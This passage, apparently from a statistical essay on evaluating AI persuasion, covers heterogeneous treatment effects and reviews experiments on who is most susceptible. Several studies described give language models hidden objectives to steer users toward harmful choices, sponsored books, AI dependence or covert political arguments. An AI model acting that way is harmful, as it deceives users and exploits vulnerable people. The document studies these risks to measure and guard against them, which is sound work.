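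If nobody ends above 70 after the neutral chat but 5% end above 90 after the persuasive one, the persuader moved at least 5% of people by more than 20 points, because those people would otherwise have ended at 70 or below. With $y = 90$ and $\delta = 20$, the formula gives 100% − 95% = 5%. If 10% of people ended above 70 after the neutral chat, the same cut-off would not show that anyone moved that far, because everyone above 90 might have been above 70 anyway. Ratings after the two chats usually overlap a good deal, so an evaluator can expect such proof only when effects are very large.

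### Why quantiles and variances can mislead

Comparing the two groups' 95th percentiles instead of their averages doesn't give the effect on the most affected 5% of people. Suppose three people would rate a policy 20, 50 and 80 after the neutral chat, and 50, 80 and 20 respectively after the persuasive one. Both chats produce the same set of ratings, so their percentiles are the same too, but the persuasive chat raises two people's ratings by 30 points and lowers the third person's by 60.

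According to Fan and Park, differences between quantiles match the quantiles of user-level effects only if the persuader keeps everyone in the same order and the differences grow from the bottom of the scale to the top. Persuasion could easily break the second condition even if the order stays the same. If ratings of 20, 50 and 80 become 50, 60 and 80, the lowest rating changes most and the highest doesn't change. An evaluator who looked for strongly affected people at the top of the scale would miss them.

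Comparing variances can mislead too. It seems natural that a persuader who moves some people much more than others would make the ratings more spread out, and that equal variances therefore mean equal effects. But the variance of user-level effects also depends on the correlation $\rho$ between each person's two potential outcomes:

$$\sigma_\tau^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

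Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the ratings in the two groups. Suppose both are 20 points, the average effect is 4 points, and user-level effects are normally distributed. If $\rho$ is 1, everyone moves by exactly 4 points. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the standard deviation of user-level effects is 8.9 points, and the most affected 10% move by about 20 points on average. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the standard deviation is 20 points, and the most affected 10% move by about 39 points on average. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) uses a similar example to show that the tail mean can vary widely while the data stay the same.

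The two groups may well have equal variances even when a persuader strongly affects a minority of users. People with low ratings have the most room to rise, and raising them brings them closer to everyone else, which can offset the variation that uneven effects add. Unequal variances are more informative, because the standard deviation of user-level effects must be at least the difference between the two groups' standard deviations. If those are 25 and 20 points, the effects have a standard deviation of at least 5 points.

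### Groups chosen in advance

The simplest way to look for vulnerable people is to name some groups before seeing the data, such as people over 65 or people who score high on a loneliness scale, and estimate the average effect in each. Naming the groups in advance matters because an analyst who tests enough of them will find an apparent difference by chance. If none of 20 unrelated traits makes any difference, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) notes that medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require researchers to register subgroups beforehand. Economists have begun to do the same. Of 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals, 76 reported at least one subgroup analysis.

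The evaluator then has to test the difference between the groups' effects. The research methods blog Data Colada describes the common mistake of concluding that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose the effect is 6 points for older people and 3 for younger people, each with a standard error of 2. Only the effect for older people is significant, but the difference between the effects is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, which could easily be due to chance.

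Detecting a difference in effect between groups takes far more data than detecting an average effect. With $n$ participants, half of them in each condition, and ratings with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average effect is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If we split the participants into two equal groups, such as men and women, each group's estimate uses half as many people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the average effect and a standard error of $4\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

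Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample. If the difference is only half as large, the standard error has to halve again, which takes another factor of four. This is the reasoning behind the title of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). (An interaction is a difference between groups in the effect of a treatment.)

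Suppose a persuader moves men's ratings by 5 points and women's by 3, and ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The average effect is 4 points and the difference is 2. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of a significant result needs about 780 participants to detect the average effect and about 12,500 to detect the difference. With 780 participants, the chance of detecting the difference is about 11%.

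The factor of 16 depends on assuming that the difference is half the average effect. If the persuader moved men by 8 points and women not at all, the difference would be twice the average effect, and 780 participants would be enough. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern for an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction twice that size takes 664 people, one of equal size takes 2,656, and one half the size takes 10,624.

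Suppose an experiment with 100 lonely people finds an effect, and the researcher wants to add people who aren't lonely because they suspect the effect is 70% smaller in that group. By Data Colada's calculation, a study of both groups needs 800 people to have the same chance of detecting that difference as the first experiment had of detecting its effect.

Vulnerable groups may also be small. If the group makes up 5% of participants instead of half, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 66,000 people. But the concentrated harm that averages hide involves much larger differences. If a persuader moves 5% of people 20 points further than everyone else, about 660 participants are enough, which is fewer than the average effect needs in the earlier example. Only 33 of them would belong to the group, so the estimate of its effect would be rough. The difficulty with severe, concentrated effects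 is therefore less the size of the sample than knowing which trait to measure. (Groups much rarer than this need special sampling.)

Testing many groups makes the sample size problem worse. The simplest correction for 20 tests is to require a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which nearly doubles the sample needed for each test. Less strict corrections also make differences harder to detect. In the sponsored product study, none of the differences between the five models was significant in any condition after such a correction, even though the models' rates ranged from 28.7% to 50.6% when the persuasion was subtle.

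### Groups that an algorithm finds

When nobody knows which traits matter, a causal forest can search many of them at once. Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed the method in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015). The forest consists of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly divides the participants in two. Each split uses the trait and cut-off that best separate large effects from small ones, whereas a tree for predicting ratings would separate high ratings from low ones. A causal tree might divide people at a loneliness score of 6 because the persuasive chat raises ratings by 9 points above that score and by 2 points below it. In each final group, the estimated effect is the mean rating after the persuasive chat minus the mean after the control.

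The algorithm picks cut-offs that show a large difference, so the true difference is usually smaller. Wager and Athey therefore use "honest" trees, which choose the divisions with one part of the data and estimate the effects with another. The forest repeats this on many random subsamples. To predict the effect on one person, it gives the most weight to the participants who most often land in the same final group as that person.

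Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, applied a causal forest to data from 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The researchers estimated the gap in belief change between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it. This gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move, while frequent AI users were harder. Age and political identification were not reliably associated with how far people moved.

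This is good evidence that movability varies with traits an evaluator can measure, but two features of the design make it hard to infer vulnerability from movability. Participants chose their own theories, and the swing ranged from 18.3 points for an Area 51 cover-up to 38.7 for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, so some people may have looked movable because of the theory they chose. The study also had no neutral control, so a large swing may come mostly from the model talking people out of a theory. Women, for instance, were more movable than men mainly when the model argued against the conspiracy.

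Algorithms can also find differences that don't exist. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated an experiment with 1,000 observations in which the treatment had no effect on anyone. They trained a random forest, an ordinary prediction algorithm, on half the data, and it predicted that effects would vary. They also point out that Wager and Athey's confidence intervals are valid only with a small number of traits, but many experiments record dozens.

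Their own method works with any prediction algorithm, including a causal forest, and doesn't assume that the predictions are right. They applied it to a vaccination campaign in the Indian state of Haryana, where the government wanted to know where an expensive package of incentives and reminders would work best, and there was no theory about where to look. Suppose an evaluator uses it in a persuasion test with 4,000 people. Each person first answers questions about 30 traits, such as age, loneliness, debt and trust in AI. They then have either a neutral chat or a chat with a model that promotes a risky investment fund, and rate the fund from 0 to 100.

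1. Split the participants at random into a learning half and a testing half of 2,000 people each.
2. Train the algorithm on the learning half to predict the effect of the persuasive chat from a person's traits.
3. Use the trained algorithm, without any changes, to predict the effect on each person in the testing half.
4. Sort the testing half by predicted effect into five groups of 400.
5. In each group, subtract the mean rating after the neutral chat from the mean rating after the persuasive chat.
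6. Test whether the effect in the top group differs from the effect in the bottom group.
7. Compare the traits of the two groups.

The results might look like this:

| Group | Mean predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest predictions) | −5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 (highest predictions) | 13 | 8 |

The algorithm exaggerated the differences between groups, as this kind of prediction tends to. It predicted that the chat would backfire on group 1, but the chat didn't. The measured effects don't depend on the algorithm being right, though. It sorted people by traits they reported before the chat and never used the testing half's ratings, so each row compares people who were randomly assigned to the two chats. If the predictions were worthless, all five measured effects would be about 4 points, apart from sampling error. The effects don't have to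 follow the predicted order, and *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) provides standard errors that don't assume they do.

With ratings that have a standard deviation of 20 points, each measured effect has a standard error of 2. The 6-point difference between the top and bottom groups has a standard error of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.034, which is significant at the 5% level. Another random split of the same 4,000 people might give a quite different result, and an analyst could be tempted to report the most striking one. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many splits and report the median. In an early version of the paper (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017), they also doubled the median p-value to allow for the variation between splits. If 0.034 were the median, the adjusted value would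 be 0.068, and the evaluator couldn't rule out at the 5% level that everyone responds alike.

Even 4,000 participants may therefore be too few to find vulnerable groups, although they are plenty for estimating the average effect. Searching for groups takes more data than testing a group named in advance, so Chernozhukov and colleagues advise researchers to specify any trait they consider important before the experiment. An evaluator can test a short list of registered groups and also use the algorithm to look for others.

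Comparing traits in step 7 may show that people in the top group are lonelier, but this doesn't establish that loneliness makes them persuadable, because they may also be older or in debt. The cause may not matter much for deciding whom to protect, since a safeguard can target lonely users either way. It matters more if the developer hopes to reduce the risk by making users less lonely.

### The average effect among the worst affected

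Evaluators may want one number for the people at greatest risk, without having to defend a particular choice of groups. Jeong and Namkoong propose one in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020). The evaluator sets a minimum group size, such as 20% of the population, considers every group at least that large that the measured traits can define, and finds the most harmful average effect among them.

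The worst-case figure is meant for populations that differ from the one in the experiment. Suppose lonely people make up 20% of a test sample but nearly all the users of a companion app. The overall average would be a poor guide to the app's effects, while the worst-case figure for a 20% share would be at least as high as the average for lonely participants. Jeong and Namkoong recommend this caution for important decisions that need to benefit every group. They note that it can be excessive when only a few traits are likely to change, and suggest applying the worst case to those traits alone.

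In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus uses the tail mean of predicted effects, the average effect among the people whose traits predict the worst effects. Kallus proves that the true tail mean must be at least as bad, because people with the same traits can respond differently.

The gap can be large. Model B moves 50 of 1,000 users by 80 points and has no effect on the rest. Suppose 200 users are lonely, and 40 of the 50 affected users are among them. The average effect is then 16 points for lonely users and 1 point for the others. An evaluator who knows only which users are lonely would estimate the tail mean for the worst-affected 5% as 16 points, when the true figure is 80. If the evaluator had measured only traits unrelated to the effect, the estimate would be 4 points, the overall average.

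The choice of traits also affected the results in the French counselling data. Switching to public counselling raised the chance of finding work by 1.22 percentage points on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. Using a long list of traits, Kallus found that the average effect among the worst-affected 56% of people was negative. A few large losses can make a group's average negative, so this doesn't mean that the switch harmed 56% of people. Using only four traits (age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region), Kallus found no significant risk. So if an evaluation checks only age, gender and education and finds no vulnerable groups, that is weak evidence that there are none.

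Kallus also derives limits on how much worse the true tail mean could be. They depend on how much effects vary among people with the same traits. In the simplest case, where traits predict nothing, the average effect among the most affected share $\alpha$ of people is at most

$$\bar{\tau} + \sigma_\tau \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

Model B reaches this limit exactly. Its average is 4 points and its spread is 17.4, so for the top 5% the formula gives 4 + 17.4 × 4.36 = 80.

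This formula is of little use with only one outcome per person. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups, the standard deviation of user-level effects could be anything from 0 to 40, and at 40 the limit on the tail mean is larger than the whole scale. Researchers can estimate the standard deviation of the effects by testing each person repeatedly and fitting a mixed-effects model. If the average effect is 4 points and the standard deviation is 5, the most affected 5% can't average more than about 26 points, whatever the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality, a similar calculation, shows that at most 1.2% of users could have moved by 50 points or more.

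## Individual differences in experiments on persuasion and deception

Several calculations so far have used an invented spread of 5 points. Researchers who study political persuasion have good reasons to think that the true spread is small. But some people seem to fall for fraud again and again, which suggests that the spread is large.

### Similar effects across groups

*Persuasion in Parallel*, by the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2022), makes the best-known case that everyone responds to persuasive information by moving in the same direction by about the same amount. In a series of randomised experiments, partisans on both sides changed their views roughly in parallel. If Democrats start at 70 and Republicans at 30, for example, an argument might move them to 74 and 34.

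Coppock (2016) had earlier examined 20 experiments and found that people shifted their views slightly towards the information they were given, and that most of the changes lasted at least ten days. No group moved away from the information, whether defined by demographics, prior attitudes or both. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested five opinion pieces in two experiments (*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*). The articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. There was limited evidence that the effect differed by party.

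These findings make sense if persuasion works mainly by supplying information. Most people know little about most policies, so a relevant fact is new to nearly everyone. In their study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, was less persuasive than that basic instruction.

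Coppock's position also deserves some extra weight because published studies probably exaggerate differences between groups. Researchers have more to gain from reporting a difference than from reporting none. But his claim is about persuasive information, so it doesn't cover cues such as learning where one's party stands. It also may not extend to guilt trips or false urgency, which supply little information.

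A second line of evidence comes from personalisation. If different people respond to different messages, a persuader who knows something about them should do better by tailoring its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in three ways:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating and the participant's written explanation of it.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant.
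- They trained a second model to use the same information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point. The researchers conclude that the findings support theories in which people differ only a little. Other results are more mixed, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites both studies in which tailored messages beat generic ones and large studies in which tailoring added little.

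However, the gain from personalisation reflects only differences in which message works best on each person. In the earlier table of four users and three persuaders, urgency is the best single prompt, with an average effect of 9 points. Choosing the best prompt for each user would change only Tom's, to flattery, and raise the average to 10.25. That is a gain of just 1.25 points, although the users' own averages range from 2 to 14. Ravi is easy to persuade with any prompt, so information about Ravi doesn't help in choosing one. A small gain may also mean that the models made poor use of the information they had about users.

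### Large differences inside similar groups

Persuasion can have similar average effects on two parties even when its effects on people within each party differ widely. Suppose the effects on individual users have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a persuader moves one party by 5 points on average and the other by 3. If the parties are the same size, party membership accounts for 1% of the variance in effects (1 out of 100). A researcher could correctly report that the parties respond similarly, even though the other 99% of the variance is between people in the same party.

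Even if people differ greatly in susceptibility, a characteristic that is only weakly connected with it produces only a small difference between groups. For example, if education has a correlation of 0.2 with user-level effects, it accounts for 4% of their variation. Coppock's tests could therefore miss large differences between people, although it is reasonable to argue that some group should stand out, given that he tested many characteristics and their combinations and that most psychological traits have at least some connection with age, education or politics.

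In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, how much people changed their beliefs had no reliable association with age or political identification, but a causal forest that combined many traits showed that it varied a good deal from person to person. Comparing only parties and age groups would have missed this variation, although some of it may reflect the conspiracy theories people chose.

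Measured effects also vary with participants' initial views. In their study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the effect in the average condition was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the persuader. Those participants could move further toward the persuader's position, so the difference doesn't prove that they were more susceptible.

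### Repeat clickers and scam victims

Phishing tests can measure effects on individuals more directly than most persuasion experiments do. An employer sends staff a series of fake scam emails and records who clicks. Nobody can click on a link they never received, so the test needs no control condition, and each click is an effect of that email on that user.

Suppose 1,000 employees each receive five test emails, and 10% of the emails get a click. If everyone has the same 10% chance of clicking on each email, about nine people will click on three or more by luck alone. If instead 900 employees have a 5% chance and the other 100 have a 55% chance, the overall click rate is still 10%, but about 60 people will click on three or more. A few repeat clickers are therefore no evidence of a vulnerable group unless there are many more than chance predicts, which would be good evidence that employees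 differ.

Employees may click on simulated phishing emails at different rates even if they are equally susceptible. Someone in accounts who opens invoices all day may click more often than a colleague who rarely reads email, and some employees may have received more convincing emails than others. An employer can reduce both problems by sending everyone the same emails in a random order and comparing people who do similar jobs. Even then, the results may not show who is most susceptible to a scam run by a chatbot, which can answer objections and try again. The people who click too quickly on a single email may not be the ones who give in after a long conversation.

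Statistics on scam victims are harder to interpret, because they cover only people whom a scammer contacted and deceived, and who then reported it. Suppose older and younger people are equally likely to fall for the same message, but older people receive twice as many messages and have five times as much to lose. Their losses per person will be ten times higher. In this example, older people are more vulnerable, and a bank would be right to give them extra protection, but they are no more susceptible. An experiment that found no effect of age on persuasion would not contradict the loss figures.

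### Five conversations with the same adviser

Jones and colleagues tried repeatedly to influence participants through conversation. Most participants in their four experiments had five conversations with the same adviser. In three of the experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire about their susceptibility to persuasion.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Most then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer was correct. It disagreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations and in the fifth.

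The researchers varied whether the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. They also varied what participants learned about its record.

- **Experiment 1** (123 students) revealed the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question on which the participant felt unsure.
- **Experiment 2** (128 students) was the same but gave no feedback.
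- **Experiment 3** (420 students) assigned feedback at random. The fifth conversation was about the correct answer that the participant had given most confidently, so the adviser had to talk them out of it. Half the participants had no conversations and saw only a hint that named an answer.
- **Experiment 4** (386 adults from an online panel) gave feedback to everyone who received advice, and compared a language model with human advisers, who were other participants. The questions were again ones on which participants felt confident.

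The table shows how often the language model won people over in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

A bad record reduced the adviser's influence a lot when participants received feedback, but made no significant difference when they didn't. In Experiment 3, an assistant that had been wrong in every conversation persuaded 48% of people to give up a correct answer, even though participants' average confidence in these answers was 95%.

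None of the experiments had a group that simply answered the final question again, so Jones and colleagues used participants' stated confidence to estimate how many would have switched by chance. They estimated about 40% for Experiment 1 and 3% for Experiment 3. Chance could therefore explain much of the 61% in Experiment 1, while most of the 48% in Experiment 3 was probably due to the adviser. Both comparisons depend on people reporting their confidence accurately.

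Trust in the language model started high and fell when participants learned of its mistakes. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. People who noticed a problem didn't always change their behaviour. In Experiment 1, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still sided with it in the last conversation.

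In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback who disagreed with the adviser accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. In signal detection terms, those rates give a discrimination $d'$ of 0.93 and a response bias $c$ of −0.41, so people had some ability to tell true from false and a strong tendency to accept. With bare hints, they accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones, giving a $d'$ of −0.21 and a $c$ of 0.57. Talking to the model therefore made people better at telling true answers from false ones, but also more likely to believe the false ones. These rates combine many people, so they don't show whether everyone changed in the same way.

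Confidence protected people mainly when they were right. The researchers pooled the trials in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. They estimated that the language model would persuade 82% of people who were correct and 50% confident, but only 60% of those who were correct and 90% confident. Among people who were wrong, it would persuade 83% of those who were 50% confident and 77% of those who were 90% confident.

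Some participants may look resistant to persuasion partly because they led the model to abandon its position, which complicates any ranking of participants. When the model argued for a false answer, it abandoned its position in 11.0% of conversations with people who initially disagreed and 2.6% of conversations with people who initially agreed. Across all conversations in which it faced disagreement, it succeeded 71% of the time when it kept its position and 8% when it abandoned it.

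### What questionnaires and transcripts predict

In Experiments 1 to 3, participants completed the ten-part Susceptibility to Persuasion scale. Within each experiment, the total score was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When Jones and colleagues pooled all three, the adviser's success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale (p = 0.005). A person two standard deviations above the mean would be about 16 points more likely to give in than a person two standard deviations below it. By comparison, feedback cut the always-wrong adviser's success rate by 27 points in Experiment 3, and replacing conversations with hints cut success by 25 points overall.

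Need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking, accounted for most of the association. People who scored lower on it were easier to persuade. It was the only part of the scale to remain significant after correction for multiple tests, and only for changes in confidence. The corrected p-value for switching sides was 0.054. Kaptein and Eckles had also found that scales of this kind explained little of the variation in responses to advertising messages.

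Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate and more confident, but no harder to persuade. This result may depend on the task. *Sensed but Not Told* cites an experiment in which the effects of deceptive arguments from language models did vary with topic knowledge and personal involvement.

Participants filled in the scale after the conversations, which may have affected their answers. Someone who had just learned that they had believed four false claims might well describe themselves as more gullible. Giving participants the scale before the first conversation would avoid this.

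People can differ widely in how likely they are to give in even when a scale predicts those differences weakly. Suppose each person has their own probability of giving in, and these probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 points. A scale that predicts a 3.9-point difference per standard deviation of its score then accounts for 61% of the variance between people. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, the same scale accounts for only 7%. The 3.9-point figure is consistent with both cases, so a researcher needs to estimate the standard deviation of the probabilities to choose between them. Each participant in Experiments 1 to 3 had only three trials in which the adviser disagreed. Three trials are too few to judge any individual, but a mixed-effects model could still estimate the standard deviation using all 671 participants.

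Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured more traits and studied more harmful choices. They gave 233 people three hypothetical scenarios each, about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as nonexistent products or coping strategies based on self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

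One version of the model tried to help the participant. A second had a hidden objective to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful version, 42.3% with the hidden objective and 41.5% with the added tactics. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version. For the helpful version in those scenarios, the paper reports 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract.

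The evidence on traits is much weaker than that on average effects. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches in the financial scenarios (p = 0.03). Unemployment and trust in AI had p-values of 0.08 and 0.09 in the same scenarios. In the emotional scenarios, people with higher normative commitment, a tendency to return favours and follow social norms, made better choices (p = 0.008).

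The survey covered at least 15 traits and background characteristics. If the researchers tested each one in both kinds of scenario, they ran at least 30 tests, and one or two p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result as strong as 0.008 would be about 22%. The two significant traits are worth testing again, but they do not yet show whom manipulation affects most. A trait that predicts switching to harmful options also may not predict susceptibility to manipulation, because some participants switched after talking to the helpful version. A trait predicts susceptibility only if it makes a larger difference with the manipulative versions than with the helpful one.

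To protect participants, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental health conditions. This was a sensible precaution, but it probably removed some of the people most at risk. If susceptible people are less likely to enter a study, it will underestimate both the average effect and how much the effect varies between people, and a larger sample recruited the same way will not correct this.

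Another approach is to predict from the conversation who changed their mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as encouraging dependence on AI, or beneficial, such as encouraging independence. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

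Existing methods of detecting manipulation were poor predictors of how much people's beliefs changed. A score for how persuasive the model's messages were had a correlation of 0.14 with the size of the belief change, and a detector for unethical persuasion strategies had a correlation of −0.02. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict efficacy. When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict the belief change directly, the predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual change, and systematically underestimated its size.

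A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation, so transcripts could be useful for finding conversations that deserve a closer look. But the predictions underestimate large changes, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding the people most affected. The predicted changes are also before-and-after differences, which include movement that would have occurred without persuasion. A model may predict them well without identifying users who are generally susceptible, because views shift more on some topics than others or because the user writes "you've convinced me" near the end.

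### Opinions, purchases and advice

Individual differences may matter less for some decisions than for others. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it actively promoted them. The limits for yes-or-no outcomes imply that active promotion led between 34% and 61% of people to choose a sponsored book when they otherwise would not have.

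At least a third of the participants were therefore open to this influence, so it is hard to describe the problem as one that affects only a vulnerable minority. Most readers would presumably be happy with many different books, so a recommendation can easily change which one they choose. People are much more resistant to a request to transfer their savings, and perhaps only the most susceptible would agree.

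The same difference in susceptibility can look small in one setting and large in the other. Suppose susceptibility follows a normal distribution, and a person agrees to a request if their susceptibility exceeds the threshold for that request. In the general population, 60% choose the promoted book, and 1% fall for the scam and lose their savings. In a group whose average susceptibility is half a standard deviation higher, 77% choose the book and 3.4% fall for the scam. Members of this group are only 1.3 times as likely as the general population to choose the book, but more than three times as likely to fall for the scam.

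This is one way Coppock and people who work with fraud victims could both be right. Modest differences in susceptibility would be easy to miss in studies of opinion but would still produce concentrated harm when the request is extreme. However, the calculation assumes that the same kind of susceptibility governs both decisions, and someone who picks whatever book a chatbot suggests may be very careful with money.

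How far people move is also weak evidence of whether the movement harms them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether chatbots push users further in the direction they already favour by flattering and agreeing with them. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a pool of 30 that included investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

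The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence but did not drive people further apart than they were without AI. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

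People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the information. In the conspiracy experiment, however, frequent users were harder to persuade. Both results could be true if experience makes people better at using advice and more cautious about one-sided arguments. An evaluator who treated every large shift as a sign of vulnerability would classify frequent users as more vulnerable in one study and less vulnerable in the other.

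The convergence is also an average, so the two sides could end up closer together even if a chatbot helped most people reconsider but drove 2% of participants to extremes. An experiment like this, with ten decisions per person, could help test for such a minority if each participant made some decisions with the chatbot and some without it.

### Whether susceptibility carries over between models

The largest gap in the evidence is that these experiments don't show whether people who are susceptible to one model are also susceptible to another. Jones and colleagues used only one language model in each experiment. Sabour and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout, as did Shen and colleagues. The book study used five models, but each participant in the chatbot conditions talked to only one. Its results can show whether the models are equally persuasive on average, but not whether they persuade the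 same people.

Experiments with several persuasive tactics don't answer this either. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people 12 tasks each and suggest that vulnerability depends on context and is not necessarily a fixed trait of the user. But they mainly compared tactics, such as appeals to authority and emotional urgency, which can differ in average effect whether or not the same people respond most strongly to all of them. Kaptein and Eckles found differences between people that persisted over two weeks, but these were differences in how people responded to one strategy relative to another.

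Harrington and colleagues checked whether speakers whose voices were difficult for one system were also difficult for the next. To do the same for persuasion, an evaluator would need to estimate each participant's user-level effect for two models and correlate the estimates.

This takes many conversations. With a spread of 5 points and noise of 20, 64 conversations with each model give a reliability of 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. For two models, each participant would need 128 conversations, or about 30 hours at 14 minutes each. If the spread is 10 points, 16 conversations per model give the same reliability, and the total falls to about seven and a half hours. A study of that length is realistic if the sessions take place over several weeks, which would also show whether the differences last.

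The evaluator should use separate control trials for each model, even though sharing them would save time. Suppose each participant has equal numbers of trials with model A, with model B and with a neutral chat, and the evaluator subtracts the same neutral average from the averages for both models. If a participant's neutral ratings happen to be low, both models will seem to have a large effect on that person. The two sets of estimates would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if users did not differ from one another in how they responded to either model.

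If susceptibility carries over from one model to another, a developer could recruit a panel of people who have proved easy to persuade, with their consent and suitable safeguards, and test each new model on them. If it doesn't, each model has its own set of vulnerable users, and a developer would have to look for them again with every release.

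## Exposure and rare severe cases in ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers expose each participant to about the same number of influence attempts, but in ordinary use some people encounter many and others encounter none. If the attempts are independent, someone who gives in to 1% of them but encounters 100 has a 63% chance of giving in at least once, compared with 20% for someone who gives in to 20% of attempts but encounters only one.

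As with stakes, multiplying average exposure by average susceptibility gives the wrong total if the two are correlated. Suppose 90% of users face one attempt a month and give in to 1% of attempts, while the other 10% face 20 attempts and give in to 5%. Average exposure is 2.9 attempts and average susceptibility is 1.4%, so multiplying them gives about 4 successful attempts a month per 100 users. The actual number is about 11, and 10 of those are in the smaller group.

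### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

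- **Covert** (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- **Overt** (632 people): participants used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.
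- **Control** (1,106 people): participants used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and had a neutral conversation during the final survey.

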